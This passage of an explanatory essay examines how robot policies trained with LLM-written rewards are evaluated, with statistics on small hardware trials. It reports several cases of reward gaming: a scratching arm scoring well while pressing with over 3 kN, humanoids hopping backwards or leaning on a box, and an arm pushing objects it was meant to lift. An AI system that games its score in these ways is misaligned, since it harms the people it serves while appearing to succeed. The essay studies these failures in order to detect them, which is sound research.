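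A policy can also score highly while behaving dangerously. In Assistax, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm helps a person, one scratching policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward while, at one point, pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Unlike the imaginary reward for the itch, this reference reward includes contact force, so its designers had considered the problem, but their formula still gave a high score to a policy that would hurt someone. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

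The simulated force may be too high, because simulated collisions can produce brief spikes and few arms designed to work near people could press that hard for long. A real arm might exert far less, but if a policy earned a high score while pressing too hard, the reward still did little to discourage excessive force.

### Where people and scores disagree

The table compares the raters' judgements of completion with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the raters and the benchmark put the clips in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

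| Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: an arm moves objects, drawers and buttons | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo: simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax: an arm helps a person | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

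When human ratings and benchmark scores correlate poorly, either could be wrong. On HumanoidBench, people gave much lower ratings than the benchmark because it rewards upright forward motion that they did not regard as walking. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark, probably because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. The correlation of 0.26 is also hard to interpret on its own. When nearly every human rating is close to the minimum, the ratings barely differ from one another, so the gap between the average human rating and the average benchmark score is more informative.

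Naturalness also differs somewhat from intention, since someone who needs a robot to carry boxes might not care if it walks oddly. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83), and both had co-written the paper, so they knew what it was investigating. Most completed tasks looked acceptable, and only 11 of the 75 clips that people rated as largely complete were highly unnatural. Still, some unnatural behaviour does conflict with what people intend, such as hopping backwards when the task is to walk, or scratching someone in a way that injures them.

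### Why better physics would not correct the score

A better simulator changes which runs the simulated robot can produce, but not the score the fitness function gives each run. With a perfect simulator, $\Omega_M$ and $\Omega_{M^*}$ would be identical, so simulator exploitation would be impossible. Every unwanted run that a real robot can perform would still be possible, with the same score.

Suppose a normal walk and a backward hop each earn 700 points from the reference reward. A more accurate model of friction or of the motors can make their scores differ only if it makes one of them harder to perform. People can hop backwards, and a capable humanoid presumably could too.

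A more accurate physics simulation might rule out some of the other strange gaits, because the learned policies often flailed their limbs in ways that real motors might be unable to reproduce. But the search would then select the next-highest-scoring candidate, which could be the backward hop.

A stronger search would not solve the problem either. The BIRD paper found that no method, including its own two, consistently combined success with natural behaviour on Assistax and HumanoidBench. It expects the gap between scores and naturalness to widen as reward search improves, unless the search optimises for naturalness or receives feedback on it. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits how these searches work.

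### Pushing instead of picking

In *ANYTASK*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that an LLM-written reward led to the wrong behaviour in an ordinary manipulation task. Their system uses language models to invent tasks for a robot arm, write the simulation code and produce demonstrations, which then train other policies by imitation. One of its three methods for producing demonstrations, a version of Eureka, pushed objects instead of picking them up in pick-and-place tasks.

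An LLM also writes the code that tests whether an attempt succeeded, and the test covers only the start and end of the attempt. If the object has to end up 10 cm to the left, a check on its final position cannot distinguish a push from a lift. A task counts as solved if more than 10% of attempts pass the test. The Eureka version solved 73% of pick-and-place tasks by this measure, but some of the successful attempts may have pushed the object instead of lifting it.

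A real arm can push a small object across a table, so this mistake could well have survived transfer. But Gong and colleagues trained their real-world policies on demonstrations from a different method, in which an LLM writes a motion plan that uses ready-made skills such as grasping. Those policies succeeded in 44% of real attempts on average, across eight tasks with 30 trials each. The hardware results therefore don't show how a policy trained on the pushing demonstrations would have scored.

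Success checks can also fail a robot that followed its instruction. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted.

### Throwing the package

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct this kind of mistake by adding video to the search. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to break an instruction into steps and score videos of each trained policy on how well it carries out each step. RDA keeps the reward whose policy scores best and revises it to fix the faults GPT-5 describes. They compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model, instructions and computing budget for both. GPT-4.1 then rated how closely the final policies followed the instructions.

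On four whole-body humanoid tasks in simulation, Eureka's policies averaged 0.47 out of 1 for following the instruction and RDA's averaged 0.70. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly lower than Eureka's. When the instruction was to stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target, Eureka's reward produced a policy that threw the package to the target.

RDA made a similar mistake at first. Early in its search, the humanoid reached a success rate of 100% by leaning its torso against the box, and its alignment score was only 0.30. GPT-5 noticed that the hands were barely touching the box and changed the reward for moving it forward to

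$$r_{\text{forward}}\cdot\min(c_{\text{left}},\,c_{\text{right}})$$

where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure each hand's contact. Moving the box now earned nothing from this term unless both hands were on it. Over the whole search, the alignment score rose to 0.68. A search that looked only at success would have had no reason to continue past the leaning policy.

The comparison somewhat favours RDA, because its search used a video model to select policies and a video model also judged the results. Eureka, whose search selected for success, did slightly better on success. There are also no human ratings to check the alignment scores against.

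A score more detailed than task success helps, but it can still miss what people want. In ROOT's simulated crab-crawling task, a rival method matched the required pattern of foot contacts 65% of the time, compared with 48% for ROOT. People who compared the methods' crawls still preferred ROOT's overall. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that foot contacts alone may not capture what people mean by the request.

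### What a real robot exposes

A good counterargument is that bad behaviour can damage a real robot but not a simulated one. The real robot falls, its motors overheat and its parts wear out. People nearby also see and hear things that nobody thought to include in a score. On this view, behaviour that still works on hardware has passed a much broader test than the fitness function.

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) had this experience in *Olaf*, with a walking robot of the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*. The robot has a heavy head on a slim neck, with small motors under a costume, and those motors often overheated in early experiments. The researchers gave the policy the motor temperatures as an input and penalised it for letting them rise too fast near the limit. They also found the footsteps too harsh for a cartoon character, so they penalised sudden changes in the feet's vertical speed.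 On the real robot, this second penalty cut the noise by 13.5 decibels, to about a twentieth of the original sound power.

How strongly a successful trial suggests that a policy behaves as intended depends on how often unintended behaviour fails on the robot. As an invented example, suppose half of the policies that do well in simulation behave as intended, and 80% of those also work on hardware. If only 20% of the unintended ones work, a policy that passes has an 80% chance of being an intended one. If the unintended ones work just as often as the intended ones, the chance stays at 50%, so passing is no evidence of intended behaviour. Dragging gaits fit the first case because they transfer less often than intended behaviour, while backward hops probably transfer about as often and fit the second.

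Heat and wear also take time to show. Müller and colleagues model a motor's temperature $T$ as

$$\dot T=-\alpha\,(T-T_{\text{ambient}})+\beta u^2$$

where $u$ is the torque, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the motor. Under constant torque, a motor that starts at room temperature reaches a fraction $1-e^{-\alpha t}$ of its final temperature rise after time $t$. Suppose $1/\alpha$ is five minutes. The Go1 crossed its five-metre track in about 2.7 seconds, long enough for less than 1% of the rise. A 20-second trial with the cube would reach about 6%. A policy could pass either test and still overheat the motors in normal use.

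Other problems never affect the robot. Loud footsteps do not stop it from walking, and it may not record them. Whether they matter depends on its job. To make a humanoid walk quietly without relying on external force sensors, *QuietWalk* (2026) trained a model to estimate the vertical forces on the robot's feet and penalised the sum of their squares. Force on a patient is a more serious example, because a robot arm can hurt the person and carry on working. Many arms built to work near people stop when they meet too much resistance, but engineers set that limit, so the protection does not show whether the reward discourages excessive force.

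People can catch some of the remaining errors by watching the robot, but simulated video is often enough. The BIRD raters saw the flailing that way. A real robot adds what video leaves out, mainly sound, heat and touch. In the Assistax clips, even attentive viewers could not tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. Someone standing beside a real arm might be better able to tell, and the patient would certainly know where the tool was touching.

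Replacing these human raters with a video model is risky for now. The BIRD researchers compared completion ratings from Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark scores. For low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as people's. For high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people's. This difference is tentative because the samples were small and the benchmark is imperfect, but it matters because high-scoring policies are the most likely to be run on a robot. The model had also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips.

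An objection from someone in the room also has to change the reward. Müller and colleagues heard the footsteps, rewrote the reward and trained again. In DrEureka, GPT-4 finished writing the reward before the robot ran. A complaint about how the Go1 moved would not have changed the measured speed or distance.

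## How much can a few hardware trials establish?

Even for something a hardware trial does measure, such as speed, the evidence usually comes from a handful of runs. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. Each trial takes time, and someone usually has to reset the scene and record the result. According to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a thorough comparison of one robot model, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. Trials also wear out the robot and can be dangerous. By contrast, Li and colleagues point out that ordinary software usually comes with a test suite that is easy to rerun.

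DrEureka's tests on the Go1 were fairly extensive by these standards. GPT-4 wrote 16 randomization configurations for one reward. Ma and colleagues trained three policies for each configuration, each with a different random seed, and ran them on the five-metre track. If each of the 48 policies ran once, the robot ran for less than two and a half minutes in total.

### One success in sixteen

When GPT-4 chose ranges without RAPP's limits, only one policy in 16 worked. Let $p$ be the share of working configurations among all those GPT-4 might write from the same prompt. The ends of the exact 95% interval for $p$ solve

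$$1-(1-p)^{16}=0.025\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)^{16}+16p(1-p)^{15}=0.025$$

The left equation gives the value of $p$ at which even one success would be surprising, about 0.2%, and the right equation gives the value at which so few successes would be surprising, about 30%. At 30%, an engineer could expect to find a working configuration after three or four attempts, but at 0.2% it would take hundreds.

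Even so, the difference between this result and the one with RAPP is so large that chance is a very unlikely explanation. If one of the 16 configurations with RAPP's limits had scored zero, the standard deviation of the speeds would have been at least 0.43 m/s, but the published figure is 0.25 m/s. All 16 therefore seem to have produced a robot that could run, which gives an interval of 79% to 100%.

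Smaller differences are much harder to establish. Several of the Go1 averages seem to come from only three runs. With human-designed ranges, for example, the robot covered 4.83 ± 0.29 m, which is exactly what runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 m would give. With the full RAPP ranges it covered 4.33 ± 0.58 m, which matches runs of 5, 4 and 4 m. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval is

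$$\bar x\pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt3}$$

or about 2.5 standard deviations either way. The average speed with the full RAPP ranges, 1.43 m/s, could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 m/s. GPT-4's average of 1.66 m/s is well inside that interval, so the trials don't show that its narrower ranges made the robot faster.

The comparison between rewards is just as uncertain. With the human-designed ranges, GPT-4's reward produced an average speed 0.03 m/s higher than the human-written reward did. Even if the human-written reward's average came from nine runs, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.17 m/s, so GPT-4's reward could have raised or lowered the speed by 0.3 m/s.

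More runs on the track would narrow these intervals, but only for this one reward, because all 48 policies were trained on it. Researchers would have to repeat the whole search to find out how often GPT-4 writes a reward that transfers. DrEureka's three tasks provide three final rewards, and all three produced policies that worked on hardware. Even if we treat them as a random sample, which is generous, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

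### Picking the best of sixteen

Some of the best configuration's lead over the other 15 is probably luck. Suppose all 16 configurations are equally good, and their measured scores differ only through independent, roughly normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a common mean $\mu$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}]\approx\mu+1.77\,\sigma$$

The table compares this with the published results for running and for turning the cube.

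| | Running | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 configurations | 1.66 m/s | 4.67 rad |
| Published standard deviation | 0.25 m/s | 3.55 rad |
| Best configuration | 1.83 m/s | 9.39 rad |
| Best above average, in published standard deviations | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, if each score averages three independent runs | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Expected from noise alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Neither best score stands out when the published standard deviations are used as $\sigma$. But those deviations combine differences between configurations, seeds and repeated trials, while $\sigma$ in the formula should be the noise in one configuration's average score. If all the variation is noise and each score averages three runs, the right $\sigma$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt3$. The cube's best score is then 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, but luck alone would still produce a best score that high in about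 one in six sets of sixteen scores.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful. Running speed has a soft ceiling because the reward falls above 2 m/s, so a lucky run can't be very far above the average. Policies for the cube tended to do either very well or very badly. These figures are therefore only rough. They show that the best scores are weak evidence that the configurations differed, but not that the configurations were equally good.

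If a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in scores comes from real differences between configurations, the winner's expected score on a fresh test is

$$\mu+\rho\,(x_{\text{best}}-\mu)$$

where $x_{\text{best}}$ is its original score. With $\rho$ at one half, the best running policy would drop from 1.83 to about 1.75 m/s, and the best cube policy from 9.39 to about 7 radians. The published results don't reveal $\rho$, but retesting each winner would show how much of its lead was real.

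Ma and colleagues did something close to this for running. They tested the best policy and the human-designed one on artificial turf, on an outdoor pavement, and with socks on the robot's feet. The best policy matched or beat the human-designed one in every condition. If they chose the best policy using only the original track, these extra runs are fairer evidence than the 1.83 m/s result.

### Choosing a policy before it runs

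Once researchers use robot trials to choose a policy, those trials are no longer an independent test of it, even if the policy was never trained on the robot. Someone who picked one of the 16 configurations at random should expect the average speed, 1.66 m/s. The average is also a better guide than the best result for a dangerous task, where nobody would want to run 16 untested policies to find the best one.

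Simulation scores from different randomization ranges are not comparable, and Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no way to choose policies before deployment. Researchers could run all the policies under the same simulated conditions and deploy the top scorer. That works only if policies rank roughly the same in simulation as in the real world, which they did not in Text2Touch.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER to test such rankings. To measure ranking errors, they introduced a score called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated ones $S_i$,

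$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\ne(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

For each policy, this metric takes the largest real gap in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 30% of the time on the robot. The score is 0.03 if the simulator swaps the top two and 0.30 if it swaps the bottom two.

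Across six policies for a Google robot arm, SIMPLER averaged an MMRV of 0.056 and a correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real success. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on recorded data did far worse, with an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308. But one of the six policies came from the very start of its training, and weak policies are easy to tell from strong ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cautions that this kind of correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, as the 16 Go1 configurations may well have. *H2RBench* (2026) compares only four methods per task, and it pools 16 method-task pairs because rankings of four are too unstable.

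In a later test, Zhou and colleagues found that SIMPLER's accuracy depended on the policy. One policy did very poorly in simulation at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, but often succeeded at the same task in the real world.

SIMPLER also reverses DrEureka's order, using a simulator to test policies trained on real data. Those policies never trained in that simulator, so they couldn't have learned to exploit it. A simulator that ranks these policies accurately could still overrate a policy trained inside it, as happened with the Go1's dragging gait.

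### Getting more from each trial

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the simulator to estimate a policy's real success rate more precisely. Their method, SureSim, runs a small number $n$ of trials both on the robot and in a matching simulated scene, and then a much larger number $N$ in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

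$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

where $Y_i$ is a real result and $f_i$ a simulated one. If the policy succeeds in 80% of the simulated-only trials, but in the paired trials it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot, the estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%.

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, even for a bad simulator, as long as the paired scenes are a random sample of all the scenes. A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. With very many simulated trials, the variance of the estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, where $Y$ is the real result and $f$ the simulated one, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ from the real trials alone. If real and simulated results have equal variance, simulation helps only when the correlation between paired results is above 0.5. This is harder to achieve than ranking policies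 correctly, because the simulator has to predict which individual attempts fail.

In tests with robot arms, SureSim reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%, so a test that needed 40 trials would need 30 to 32. Badithela and colleagues also report a case where the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many researchers run. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 90 trials of each policy to detect a rise in success from 50% to 70% four times out of five. Running 20 trials, testing the result, and adding more if it is unclear makes a false positive more likely, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first positive result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

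Snyder and colleagues designed a test, STEP, that allows for these extra looks. Experimenters fix the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, they compare the successes so far with STEP's thresholds, and either conclude that one policy is better or run another pair. The thresholds keep the total chance of a false positive below the chosen limit, whatever the policies' true success rates. If the policies are still too close at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of this kind. It handles only success or failure, so applying it to the Go1's speeds would first require choosing a speed that counts as success.

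AutoEval has the robot run its own trials. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images of the scene, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. Another policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back, and software restarts failed motors or alerts a person. In 24 hours, one robot arm completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the system cuts human time by more than 99%. Across five tasks, the automatic scores had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run trials and an MMRV of 0.015.

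AutoEval repeats any attempt in which a motor fails and doesn't score the failed one. This makes sense for a cheap arm whose motors often fail, but some of the failures happened because the policy hit its surroundings hard. A rough policy could therefore get the same score as a gentle one. In their Go1 trials, Ma and colleagues instead gave an attempt a zero if a motor faulted, which is the better choice when the trials are meant partly to rule out rough movement.

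### Rare falls and slow failures

A run of successes also provides limited evidence of safety. If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ successes, which is roughly $3/n$ unless $n$ is small.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | $3/n$ |
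|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The same rule applies to distance. The best Go1 configuration covered the full five metres in every run. If there were three runs, the robot covered 15 metres without falling, which is still consistent with an average of one fall every five metres.

If a fall is equally likely at any moment, sixty one-minute trials are as informative about falls as one hour-long trial. They are less informative about overheating, because the motors can cool between trials. Under Müller and colleagues' heating model, with the five-minute time constant assumed earlier, a motor needs 15 minutes of continuous running to reach 95% of its final temperature rise. Simulated trials can't make up for a shorter test unless the simulator models heat, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often leave out temperature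 and wear.

Zhou and colleagues saw a slow failure of this kind when they tested one policy 450 times over about 11 hours. The scores stayed within about 10 percentage points for the first 350 attempts, then dropped after roughly eight hours. They attribute the drop to the arm's motors overheating, and now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. The pauses keep scores comparable between policies, but anyone who wants the arm to run longer without breaks would also need to know how it performs when the motors are hot.
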